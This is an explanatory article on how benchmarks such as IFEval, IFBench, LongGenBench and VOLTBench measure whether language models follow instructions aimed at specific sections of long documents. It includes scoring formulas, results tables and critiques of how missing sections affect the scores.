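# Testing whether language models follow instructions for particular sections of a long document

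## What a localised instruction is and why whole-response tests miss it

People who ask a language model to write something usually ask for more than a topic. They add requirements on length, format, wording or content, and researchers use the term *instruction following* for a model's ability to meet such requirements while still doing the task. The best-known tests of this ability check each requirement against the model's entire response. That suits a short answer. A long document has parts, though, and many requirements hold for one part only. Here is a small case:

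> Write a report for the owners on our bookshop's year. Use three sections, headed Summary, Sales and Outlook. Keep the whole report under 600 words and do not use bullet points. The Summary should explain why customers came back after the spring. The Sales section must contain the term "YoY" and must not exceed 150 words. Write the Outlook section in French.

This prompt contains seven *constraints*, single requirements that a marker can tick as met or not met. The three headings, the 600-word limit and the ban on bullet points are *global instructions*, which apply to the whole response. The other four constraints come from *localised instructions*, which apply to a named part of the output. The *scope* of a constraint is the text that determines whether it is met, so the scope of "YoY" (year over year) is only the Sales section. *Density* is the number of constraints attached to one section,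 which is two for Sales and one for each of the others. A *flat prompt* has only constraints that apply to the whole response, as this one would without its last three sentences.

Constraints also differ in how they can be checked. Ordinary code can check *verifiable constraints* by searching for "YoY", counting words or detecting French. No simple program can tell whether the Summary explains why customers came back. That is a *judged constraint*, and a second language model, the *judge*, has to read the text and decide whether it is met.

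Scope became a problem fairly recently. Mao and Chen (2026) recount in *IFHierBench* that early applications split a task into many small requests, each with a short prompt and one or two simple constraints, and used ordinary code to join the pieces. If the software requests the Sales section by itself, "contain the term YoY" is a global instruction for that request, and checking the whole response is enough to test it. Scope becomes a problem with *single-pass generation*, where the model writes the whole document in one response to one prompt.

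### How IFEval and IFBench work

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, set the pattern for later tests with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. They thought human marking was too slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and they distrusted marking by another language model because its mistakes would affect the score. They therefore used only instructions that a short deterministic program can check. The 25 types include word counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. To build the prompts, they added one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

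Even these checks can misjudge a response. If the prompt demands a particular closing sentence and the model prints it in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two versions of each score. The strict version tests the response as written. The loose version tests eight variants, covering every combination of keeping or removing the bold and italic marks, the first line and the last line, and counts the instruction as followed if any variant passes. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a response that exceeds a word limit until its first line is removed.

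There are two ways to add up the results, and nearly every later benchmark of this kind reports one or both. Let $N$ be the number of prompts. Prompt $i$ carries $n_i$ constraints, and the response to it meets $m_i$ of them. *Prompt-level accuracy*, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint:

$$\text{prompt-level accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } m_i = n_i}{N}$$

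A prompt counts only if $m_i$ equals $n_i$, so a single miss costs the whole prompt. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of individual constraints that the responses meet:

$$\text{instruction-level accuracy} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}$$

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under the strict check. The gap was modest because no prompt had more than three constraints, and it widens quickly as constraints are added. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time and its misses were independent, it would fully satisfy a three-constraint prompt about 86% of the time, the seven-constraint bookshop prompt about 70% of the time, and a twenty-constraint prompt about 36% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, so these figures are only a guide. A long document with a few requirements per chapter can easily have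 twenty constraints, so a low prompt-level score on long outputs doesn't necessarily mean that the model misses a large share of them.

By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), who noted this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on its 25 templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types of verifiable constraint and 300 prompts, most of which pair a constraint with a previously unreleased request from a real user. The new constraints are odder and harder, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions or using only words whose length is a prime number. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

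Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to models overfitting to IFEval. That is plausible, but they also set out to include challenging constraints, so some of the gap must come from difficulty alone.

Either way, the gap at the top has mostly closed. The testing company Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models, and its *IFBench Benchmark* page shows Grok 4.3 leading with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. NVIDIA reports 81.7% for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 questions five times and reports prompt-level accuracy under the loose check, the more lenient one. That leniency probably explains little of the rise, since on IFEval the loose check added only 2.4 points to GPT-4's prompt-level score. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index of model intelligence because the benchmark no longer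 separated the strongest models. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a top IFEval score of 95.0% that month, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

So the best current models meet short lists of global, verifiable constraints most of the time, but neither benchmark was built to measure how well they follow the last three sentences of the bookshop prompt.

### The false pass

Existing checkers can wrongly pass a response when they are reused on prompts with sections, as Mao and Chen show with an example from finance. A prompt asks for an analysis report with an Executive Summary, which must contain a subsection called Highlights made up of a single sentence that mentions "YoY". A checker that searches the whole response will pass the constraint "Highlights mentions YoY" if the term appears in any other section, even when the model has left out the Executive Summary and Highlights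 with it.

Checking the whole response can also fail a correct one. Which error occurs depends on the kind of constraint. If a word is required, or required at least three times, a whole-text search can wrongly pass a response but can't wrongly fail one, because every word in a section is also in the whole text. A whole-text check for a required language, a ban on commas or a maximum length can only make the opposite error, because the whole text complies only if every section does. Applying the bookshop's 150-word limit for Sales to the whole report would fail a correct 500-word report. Applying the French check to the whole report would fail it unless the Summary and Sales sections were also in French, which nobody requested. Checks for an exact count can make either error.

 

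A false pass does more damage than a false fail because it is harder to notice. People soon notice a check that fails every good response, but one that passes bad responses just produces a high score. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between requiring "a paragraph in French somewhere" and requiring "section 2.1 in French", but a whole-response check can test only the first.

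None of this makes the published IFEval scores wrong. Its prompts contain almost no localised instructions, so its checks mostly fit its prompts.

Goldstein and colleagues write that IFEval and IFBench verify every constraint against the entire response, but one of IFEval's 25 instruction types is an exception. It fixes the number of paragraphs and the first word of one of them, for instance the third of five. To check this, the code has to split the response at the blank lines, count the pieces and look at the first word of the third. Even this small localised check is fragile, because a greeting followed by a blank line counts as a paragraph and moves every later one down a place. IFBench has a few similar rules, such as requiring a keyword in a given sentence, or even as a given word of that sentence. In all of these rules, the part is identified only by its position in the text. It has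 no heading or subject of its own, and the requirement concerns a single word.

### How common localised instructions are

How much the gap matters depends on how often people write such prompts. Mao and Chen looked for them in a public collection of prompts from open-source applications on GitHub. They filtered the collection by project popularity and prompt length, then kept the 1,232 prompt templates with at least one explicit output requirement. They used GPT-5.4 to label the format each template requires and how deeply its requirements are nested.

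About half of the templates require only free text. The other 606 specify a format, such as labelled sections, JSON (a standard way of writing data as named fields), a list or a document with headings. Of these, 411 (67.8%) have at least one nested part with its own requirement. The nesting goes one level down in 255 templates, two levels in 131, and three or more in 25. On average, output requirements make up 46.4% of a template's text.

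The 67.8% is a share of only the templates that specify a format; as a share of all 1,232 templates, it is a third. A language model assigned the labels. The nested part may also be a single JSON field of a few words, far shorter than a chapter of a novel. The survey is therefore good evidence that developers routinely attach requirements to parts of an output, but weak evidence of how often anyone does so in a long document. Mao and Chen then built their benchmark, IFHierBench, around the nesting they had found.

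### What a localised test has to do

Any test of localised instructions has to take four steps, whatever the document:

1. Name the part, in terms that both the prompt and the checker can use: a heading, a chapter number, a field, a position.
2. Find that part in the output.
3. Apply the check to that part alone.
4. Decide how to score a part that is missing.

A whole-response test applies each constraint $c$ to the full document $D$, computing $c(D)$. A localised test searches $D$ for the part named $p$ and applies $c$ only to the text the search returns, $e(D,p)$, computing $c(e(D,p))$. It also needs a rule for when $e(D,p)$ is empty.

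The second step is harder than it looks. A model that writes the Outlook section in French may well translate the heading to "Perspectives", and a program searching for "Outlook" would then miss a section that any reader would recognise. Looser matching would find it, but might select the wrong text in another response. Mao and Chen reduce the problem by using formats that a program can parse. Their checker first isolates the section under a heading, or the value of a JSON field, then looks for the next part inside that text, and runs a test only once it has the right piece.

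The fourth step can change which model scores higher. If Mao and Chen's checker cannot find a part, it fails that part and everything nested inside it. The alternative is to leave out the constraints that have no text to apply to. Take two responses to the bookshop prompt. The first has all three sections and meets every constraint except the two on Sales, where it omits "YoY" and runs to 200 words. It scores five out of seven, or 71%. The second has no Sales section, so it breaks the global instruction to use three sections, and the two Sales constraints have no text to apply to. It meets the other four constraints. If the two Sales constraints count as failures, it scores four out of seven, or 57%. If they are left out, it scores four out of five, or 80%, and ranks above the first response despite missing a section.

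## LongGenBench: instructions tied to a floor, a week or a city block

LongGenBench, an early benchmark for localised instructions in long documents, reports scores both with the constraints on missing sections counted as failures and with them left out. The bookshop example showed that this choice can change a ranking. Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, describe the benchmark as a "needle in a haystack" test in reverse. The model has to put required content at a set place in a long output, whereas in the original kind of test it has to find one planted fact in a long input.

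Two benchmarks have this name. The other one, *LongGenBench* (2024) by Liu and colleagues, joins many questions from existing tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic and common sense into one prompt, and the model has to answer them all, in order, in a single response. This tests whether answers stay correct over a long response, but no instruction applies to a named part of it. Researchers still use both benchmarks and sometimes mix them up. For example, *Dialogue Without Limits* (2025) credits Liu and colleagues with the benchmark of diaries and floor plans, which is by Wu and colleagues. Papers that report LongGenBench results on "GSM8K" or "MMLU", as *Moment-KV* (2026) does, are using the question-answering benchmark.

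### The tasks

Wu and colleagues use four scenarios, each a document made of numbered or dated units. Each scenario has a short version, with a target output of about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a long version, with a target of about 32,000. Wu and colleagues estimate about 1.5 tokens per word, so the targets are roughly 11,000 and 21,000 words.

| Scenario | Short version (16K) | Long version (32K) |
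|---|---|---|
| Diary | 52 weekly entries | 365 daily entries |
| Restaurant menu | 52 weekly menus | 365 daily menus |
| Skyscraper | 100 floors | 300 or 361 floors (the paper gives both) |
| City plan | 100 blocks (10 × 10) | 361 blocks (19 × 19) |

There are 100 prompts for each scenario at each length. The localised instructions in them come in three types, which the skyscraper shows best:

- A *single instruction* applies to one unit. Floor 34 must have an aerial gym, and floor 54 a law firm.
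- A *range instruction* applies to a run of neighbouring units. Floors 1 to 9 must be a shopping mall.
- A *periodic instruction* repeats at a fixed interval. From floor 20 on, every tenth floor must have a small aerial garden.

Each prompt contains five single instructions, one range instruction and one periodic instruction. Wu and colleagues draw them from more than 20 templates per type and choose their positions at random, so that the instructions are spread across the whole document.

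The seven instructions in the skyscraper example produce 23 constraints, because the benchmark checks each floor separately. The mall accounts for nine, the gardens for another nine (floors 20, 30 and so on up to 100) and the single instructions for five. Most floors have no special instruction, so the model can put anything there.

The rest of the prompt requires a separate entry of at least 150 words for every floor, with a fixed marker before each one so that the output is easy to split into floors. The prompt ends with the opening of the first entry, "Floor 1:", so that the model continues from there instead of refusing or going off topic.

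### From a response to three scores

The evaluation goes like this:

1. A program cuts the response at the markers, which gives one piece of text per floor.
2. The prompt supplies a checklist, for instance floor 11: small art gallery; floor 32: corporate headquarters; floor 33: corporate headquarters.
3. The program looks up the floor for each item on the list. If the model never wrote that floor, there is nothing to check.
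4. If the floor exists, a judge reads the text of that floor alone and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it includes a small art gallery.
5. The program counts the answers.

The markers and numbers make sections much easier to find, because a model is much less likely to change a floor number than to translate or rephrase a heading. The judge receives only one floor at a time, so an art gallery on floor 12 can't cause floor 11 to pass by mistake.

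Three scores come out of this. Suppose a prompt requests $U$ units and the model writes $W$ of them. The prompt contains $K$ localised constraints, $E$ of them fall on units that exist, and the response meets $M$. *Completion rate* is the share of requested units that the model wrote. The other two scores share the name Specific Task Instruction Completion, or STIC. *STIC-1* is the share of constraints met among those whose unit exists, and *STIC-2* is the share met among all of them:

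$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{W}{U} \qquad \text{STIC-1} = \frac{M}{E} \qquad \text{STIC-2} = \frac{M}{K}$$

Suppose a model has to describe 100 floors, 20 of which have a constraint, and stops after floor 60. It has described 12 of the 20 constrained floors, and 9 of those descriptions meet their constraints. The completion rate is 60/100, or 60%. STIC-1 is 9/12, or 75%, and STIC-2 is 9/20, or 45%.

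Here the first two scores multiply to the third, since 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. That isn't true in general. From the definitions,

$$\text{STIC-2} = \text{STIC-1} \times \frac{E}{K}$$

so the product works only if $E/K$ equals $W/U$, that is, if the model wrote the same share of the constrained floors as of all floors. In the example both shares are 60%. If more of the constraints had been low in the building, so that 16 of the 20 constrained floors existed and 12 complied, completion would still be 60% and STIC-1 still 75%, but STIC-2 would be 60%.

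Spreading the constraints unevenly across sections has the same effect. Wu and colleagues give an example suggested by a reviewer of their paper. Every floor of a three-floor building needs a washroom, and floor 1 also needs a coffee shop and a reception desk. The model writes floor 1 and one other floor, including both washrooms and the coffee shop but not the reception desk. Completion is 2/3, STIC-1 is 3/4 and STIC-2 is 3/5, but completion multiplied by STIC-1 is only 1/2. The product is lower than STIC-2 because the two written floors are 2/3 of the building but hold 4/5 of the constraints.

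Together, the two STIC scores distinguish a missing section from a disobeyed instruction. A low STIC-2 can mean that the model stopped at floor 60, or that it wrote all 100 floors and ignored the plan. A reader would notice the missing floors at once but might never notice the ignored plan. Wu and colleagues say they are considering keeping only STIC-2 because it is easier to understand, but their own results show that dropping STIC-1 would be a loss.

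### Results for the 2024 models

Wu and colleagues say they tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, though their results table has 13 rows. The two GPT models have no scores for the long version because they could not write more than 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Completion, 16K | STIC-1, 16K | STIC-2, 16K | Completion, 32K | STIC-1, 32K | STIC-2, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% | – | – | – |
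| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 34.4% | 29.2% | 63.1% | 43.3% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% | 34.4% | 27.2% | 60.5% | 36.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.3% | 29.7% | 27.1% | 66.2% | 34.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% | 23.4% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 28.9% | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 25.7% | 20.4% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 15.7% |
| LongWriter 8B | 46.0% | 32.6% | 14.2% | 34.5% | 36.3% | 10.8% |
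| Qwen2 7B | 60.0% | 23.3% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 31.7% | 12.6% |
| FILM 7B | 36.0% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 37.4% | 30.9% | 10.9% |

The best model, GPT-4o mini, met a third of its localised constraints. Missing sections explain almost none of the failures, because it wrote 97% of the floors, weeks or blocks it was asked for. In most failures, it wrote the section but filled it with something other than the required content.

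GPT-4o followed instructions better than GPT-4o mini on the units it wrote (42.9% against 34.8%), but it scored well below GPT-4o mini on STIC-2 because it left out a third of the units. Wu and colleagues report that it detected that the output would be long and gave only a few examples. Judged by STIC-2 alone, GPT-4o would seem worse at following instructions.

From 16K to 32K, average completion across the eight models with scores at both lengths falls from 72% to 53%, and average STIC-2 falls from 20% to 17%. Average STIC-1, however, rises from 28% to 35%, and it rises for all eight models. Wu and colleagues read the drop in STIC-2 as a sign that models find it hard to keep following instructions over longer texts, but the rise in STIC-1 suggests that the drop comes from units the models never wrote.

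A model that stops early faces only the early constraints, which seem to be easier, so this doesn't mean that models follow instructions better in longer documents. Wu and colleagues also found that compliance declines after about 4,000 tokens of output and keeps declining towards 16,000. It is unclear whether they counted unwritten units as failures, which would exaggerate the decline.

Wu and colleagues rank the models by completion rate multiplied by STIC-2. This penalises a missing unit twice if it has a constraint, since STIC-2 already counts that constraint as failed. Including completion rate is defensible because STIC-2 ignores the many floors without a special instruction, but it can change the ranking. At 32K, it puts Llama 3.1 8B (16.0%) ahead of Qwen2 72B (14.4%), although Qwen2 met slightly more of the constraints.

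How far to trust the exact figures depends on the judge. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, and report that it agreed with their own labels in all 300 cases that they marked by hand. An earlier version of the paper, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2024), reports the same perfect agreement for a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the scores differ. STIC-2 for Llama 3.1 70B at 16K was 21.1% in the earlier version and is 29.2% in the final one, while Qwen2 7B went down from 16.1% to 13.5%. Completion rates and output lengths are identical for both models, so the judge is the likeliest cause. At least one of the two judges must have made a fair number of mistakes, and 300 hand-marked cases did not reveal them. (Researchers have since reused LongGenBench to test judges.)

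The wording of the prompt also affects results, mainly the completion rate. When Wu and colleagues changed the order of the instruction types and had GPT-4 rewrite the closing request, Mistral 7B's completion rate fell from 81.8% to 62.3% and LongWriter 8B's from 46.0% to 24.3%. Qwen2 7B's fell by less than three points. The three models' ranking stayed the same.

None of the scores measures whether entries meet their minimum length. Going by the paper's example prompts, short-version documents should average at least 12,700 words across the four scenarios. GPT-4o mini averaged 8,940 while completing nearly every unit, so many of its entries must have been too short. It could not have written a hundred floors of 150 words each, which would take about 22,500 tokens at the paper's conversion rate, well over the model's output limit. The scores also don't measure quality, and about 45% of the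 long outputs contained significant repetition.

### Why the type of instruction matters

Wu and colleagues found that models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on range instructions and much worse on periodic ones. They show this in a chart without giving the numbers, but they also print two examples of failures. In one, a photographer's diary has to include a retreat in Bali in weeks 6 and 7 and a running club every five weeks from week 10. The model includes the retreat in both weeks but leaves the running club out of weeks 15, 35 and 45. In the other, the model correctly puts an art gallery on floor 11, but it puts a small cinema on floor 34, which should belong to a corporate headquarters, and a workshop for luxury watches on floor 60, which should have a sky garden.

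Later work does give numbers. *Dialogue Without Limits* compares ways of saving memory while a model writes. The first three rows below are for a method that keeps so much of the text that it behaves like the unmodified model on this benchmark. The last row is for an unmodified model in April 2026 and is weaker evidence because it comes from a leaderboard, Wizwand's *Long-context generation on LongGenBench*.

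| Model | Source | Single | Range | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Dialogue Without Limits* | 50% | 55% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | *Dialogue Without Limits* | 55% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | *Dialogue Without Limits* | 44% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wizwand | 34.9% | 48.8% | 13.5% |

The two rows for Llama 3.1 8B are up to 15 points apart, probably in part because *Dialogue Without Limits* used only 40 prompts and cut every output off at 8,000 tokens. Periodic instructions score lowest in every row, as Wu and colleagues found. Range instructions score highest, which they did not find, possibly because a range gets easier once it has begun. After writing that floor 32 is a corporate headquarters, the model has a reminder just above floor 33. With a garden due every ten floors, the model has no such recent reminder and has to keep count.

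### Writing compared with reading

Wu and colleagues compared LongGenBench with Ruler to test whether models forget instructions because they handle long texts badly in general. Ruler is a reading test in which a model has to find or trace information planted in a long input. Models did far better on Ruler at the same lengths, but the gap itself means little because the two tests use different tasks and their scores aren't on a common scale.

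The correlation between the two sets of scores is more useful. It was 0.51 at 16K and 0.66 at 32K, where 1 means that the scores rise together exactly and 0 means no linear relation. Wu and colleagues conclude that reading and writing long texts draw on overlapping but different skills. That is plausible, but their chart compares only five models, and correlations of this size can easily arise by chance with so few.

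Reading tests have since become much less informative. *LEAPS* (2026) describes recall tests, including parts of Ruler, as mostly saturated for the commercial models it tested on inputs of 512,000 tokens.

### Results since 2024

Most later LongGenBench scores come from research on saving memory, which uses the benchmark to check that a method doesn't damage long outputs. *FreeKV* (2025) includes results for unmodified models, with Qwen3 32B as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B completed 80.0% of its units, Qwen2.5 7B 79.6% and Qwen2.5 14B 65.8%. Multiplying these completion rates by each model's accuracy on the instructions gives 26.8%, 31.1% and 29.4%. If that accuracy leaves out missing units, as STIC-1 does, the products are roughly comparable to STIC-2, and they are in the same range as the 2024 scores.

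Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark in *LongDPO* to measure the effect of training. They trained LongWriter 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B built for long texts, on pairs of better and worse continuations at each step of a document. In one example, a diary has to mention a farmers' market every five weeks from week 10. The original model included the market in week 10 but described a family trip to a botanical garden in week 15 instead. The trained model included the market in both weeks.

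At 32K, training raised STIC-2 from 10.0% to 20.8% because the model wrote about twice as much of the document, with completion rising from 34.5% to 67.0%. It followed the instructions in what it wrote no better than before, as STIC-1 slipped from 33.6% to 32.6%. At 16K, completion and STIC-1 both improved somewhat, with STIC-1 going from 22.6% to 27.6%. A second model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, showed the same pattern at 32K, where completion rose by 26 points and STIC-1 fell by almost four.

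These later results all come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. Newer tests also use documents with many parts, and *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) includes a task with 100 sections.

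## VOLTBench: a first letter, a keyword and a theme for chosen sections

The 100-section task comes from VOLTBench, a benchmark that He, Yang and colleagues presented in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Its documents have 5 to 500 sections, and the longest has a target of 100,000 words, nearly five times that of LongGenBench's long version. The paper is mainly about length, but one version of the benchmark adds instructions for randomly chosen sections and counts how many of those sections comply.

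VOLTBench has eight tasks. Four require ordinary prose: a novel, a diary, a series of customer-service dialogues and a floor-by-floor description of a building. The other four require structured output, such as a library of Python functions or a list of company profiles. Each task comes in English and Chinese, and in simple, complex and constrained versions. The simple story prompt tells the model to write a novel with a set number of chapters and a minimum length for each, and not to stop until it has written them all. The length targets come to 200 words per section.

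### Repeated runs

VOLTBench takes its name from *volatility*, the amount by which a model's output varies when it receives the same prompt several times. He, Yang and colleagues measure it with the length variation coefficient, the standard deviation of the output lengths ($\sigma$) divided by their mean ($\mu$):

$$\text{length variation coefficient} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

For a story of 100 sections, which should run to 20,000 words, LongWriter 8B averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866, giving a coefficient of variation of 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coefficient was only 1.9%, because it wrote about 176 words every time. The coefficient means little without the average length, since a model can consistently write far too little.

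For localised instructions, variation in the number of sections matters more. Falcon3-Mamba 7B wrote an average of 41 of the 100 sections, with a standard deviation of 42, so it must have written most of the document in some runs and very little in others. The result of testing an instruction for section 60 would depend heavily on the run.

The paper reports five runs, but some of its averages can't come from five runs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, averaged 20.67 sections, which can't be the mean of five whole numbers. That average and its standard deviation of 1.70 fit three runs of 19, 20 and 23 sections. The volatility figures are rough because there were so few runs.

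### The three constraints

In the constrained version, some sections have three constraints each and the rest have none. The number of constrained sections is 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 100, depending on the document's length. He, Yang and colleagues give the matching length only for the largest number, 100, which applies to documents of 500 sections. The other numbers are consistent with constraining about one section in five at the benchmark's other lengths (5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 sections).

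The constraints on a chosen section are:

- *First letter:* the section's first word must begin with a given letter.
- *Keyword:* the body of the section must contain a given word, such as "apple".
- *Theme:* the content must follow a given topic or scenario.

The letter constraint tests whether a model can control a small detail at an exact point. The model has to override the opening it would otherwise have chosen, and it can't fix a wrong first word later in the section. Code can check the constraint by finding the section and comparing its first letter with the required one.

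The checker needs a rule for what counts as the first word. One of the paper's sample stories has the heading "Chapter 1: Awakening" and then begins "In the early morning mist". The first word could be "Chapter", "Awakening" or "In", and the paper doesn't specify which one the checker uses. The prompts for the constrained version might have settled this, but the paper doesn't include them. It also doesn't explain what the letter test would be in Chinese, which has no alphabet.

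The keyword constraint is looser, since the word can go anywhere in the section, but the model still has to keep track of it and fit it in. Code can check this too, as long as it searches only the right section. Some sections will pass by chance, especially if the word is common. A word that appears once in every 10,000 words of ordinary text has about a 2% chance of appearing in a 200-word section, and one that appears once in every 1,000 words has about an 18% chance.

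Theme is a judged constraint, and it is unclear how He, Yang and colleagues scored it. They write that they can "programmatically verify" constraints such as keyword and topic, but don't explain how a program would recognise a topic. They use a judge elsewhere in the benchmark to rate prose quality. It reads the entire response and gives it marks from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. None of these marks is for the theme of a particular section, and a mark for the whole response can't show how many sections complied.

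The quality judge also ignores length, on instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 176-word story, with two of its 100 sections written, scored 88.7% for quality.

The theme counts must therefore come from some other method, perhaps a list of related words or a second judge. A word list would turn the theme test into another keyword test. If the theme were a harvest festival, the list could pass a section that only mentions a festival and fail one that describes dancing in a barn after the last cart comes in. A judge would avoid that problem but would make other mistakes. Until the method is known, the theme results are weaker evidence than the first-letter and keyword results.

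### Passing the letter test by chance

A section can also meet the letter constraint by accident. If the benchmark draws each letter uniformly from the 26, the chance of this doesn't depend on the language, even though English words begin with T far more often than with X.

Suppose the model ignores the constraint. Let $q_a$ be the probability that it starts the section with a word beginning with letter $a$. Every word begins with some letter, so the 26 values of $q_a$ add up to 1. The benchmark picks letter $a$ with probability 1/26, whatever the model writes, so the chance of a match is

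$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_{a} \frac{1}{26}\, q_a = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{a} q_a = \frac{1}{26} \approx 3.8\%$$

A model that opened every section with "The" would pass only when the letter was T, which is still one time in 26. If sections sometimes open with a numeral, the $q_a$ add up to less than 1 and the rate is slightly lower.

The chance rate of 1/26 assumes a uniform draw, but He, Yang and colleagues say only that the letter is randomly selected. If the benchmark picked letter $a$ with some other probability $p_a$, the chance rate would be $\sum_a p_a q_a$, which is higher than 1/26 if the draw favours the letters that models tend to start with.

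If the letters are drawn uniformly, a model that wrote all 500 sections but ignored the constraints would pass about four of the 100 letter tests by chance, which is negligible for a model that passes 40.

### Results at 5 to 500 sections

He, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B, LongWriter 8B, Falcon3-Mamba 7B, Qwen3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. The paper shows the constraint results in charts, one per constraint type, and describes them in the text:

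- From 5 to 50 sections, most models comply, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. LongWriter 8B fails at every length.
- After 100 sections, the results of even the best models flatten out.
- At 500 sections, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B produce fewer correct sections than at 200.
- At 500 sections, where 100 sections have constraints, no model gets more than 40 right.

The charts show the number of correct sections. Since the number of constrained sections grows with the document, a flat line means the share of them that are correct is falling. A model with 20 correct sections at document lengths of both 100 and 200 sections has gone from 20 out of 20 to 20 out of 40.

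VOLTBench has no score for sections that meet all three constraints. If 40 sections meet each constraint, anywhere from 0 to 40 could meet all three, depending on whether the same sections meet each one. Prompt-level accuracy would be of little use, because 100 constrained sections have 300 constraints in total and hardly any response would meet them all.

He, Yang and colleagues conclude from these results that current models have a "profound inability" to track and carry out instructions deep within a long text. That conclusion follows only if the models wrote the sections in question.

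### Disobeyed or never written

The score counts sections that satisfy a constraint, so it doesn't distinguish a section the model never wrote from one where the model ignored the instruction. The charts resemble LongGenBench's STIC-2, and there is no equivalent of STIC-1.

On the story task without constraints, DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 21 of 100 sections. If it wrote as many when 20 randomly chosen sections had constraints, only about four of those 20 would exist to be checked. It could follow every instruction in the sections it wrote and still score about four out of 20. This estimate holds whether it stopped after section 21 or skipped sections throughout, because the constrained sections are chosen at random.

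More generally, if one section in five has constraints and a model writes $W$ sections, about $W/5$ of them will have constraints. A model that obeys every constraint but never writes more than 100 sections would score 20 out of 20 at 100 sections, 20 out of 40 at 200 and 20 out of 100 at 500. Its line on the chart would rise and then go flat after 100, as the lines of the best models do.

The drop between 200 and 500 sections could have a similar cause. On the plain story task, several models wrote fewer sections when the prompt asked for more. These are the average numbers of sections that He, Yang and colleagues report for English stories, rounded to whole numbers:

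| Model | 5 requested | 20 requested | 50 requested | 100 requested | 200 requested | 500 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 20 | 42 | 7 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 5 | 10 | 37 | 41 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 11 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 20 | 43 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
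| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| LongWriter 8B | 3 | 15 | 39 | 45 | 32 | 17 |

No model averaged more sections at 500 than at 50, and six averaged less than half as many.

These counts can't simply be applied to the constrained runs, though. DeepSeek-R1 wrote three of 50 sections on the plain story. At that rate, if ten of the 50 sections were constrained, it would write fewer than one of those ten on average, yet the paper lists it among the models that comply at 5 to 50 sections. The same problem arises with Llama 3.1 8B. A model that got close to 40 sections right in the 500-section task would have needed to write about 200 sections, but no model averaged more than 20 on the plain story.

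So at least some models must have written many more sections in the constrained runs than in the plain stories. The constrained runs may have used a different task. The paper doesn't name the task or report how many sections the models wrote in these runs, so readers can't calculate how much of the shortfall comes from missing sections.

There is some evidence that models broke instructions in sections they did write. He, Yang and colleagues write that, as a narrative grows, models drift from the assigned theme and follow the preceding story instead, which can only happen in a section that exists. LongWriter 8B's failures are also hard to explain by missing sections alone. It wrote about 39 of 50 sections on the plain story, more than most of the other models, but failed the constraints at every length. If it wrote a similar share in the constrained runs, most of its constrained sections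 were present but broke their instructions.

For someone who needs all 500 sections, a missing section is as much a failure as one that doesn't follow its instructions, but the remedies differ. If the model stops after section 100, the user can ask it to continue or request the document in smaller batches. Neither helps if the model writes section 60 without the keyword. The result at 500 sections is good evidence that these models could not deliver a long document with its localised instructions met, but much weaker evidence that they forgot the instructions.

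### How the documents break down

According to the lay summary of *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, a model writing a long text can fail by stopping too early, skipping sections or filling the text with repetition. Each failure affects a test of instructions for particular sections differently.

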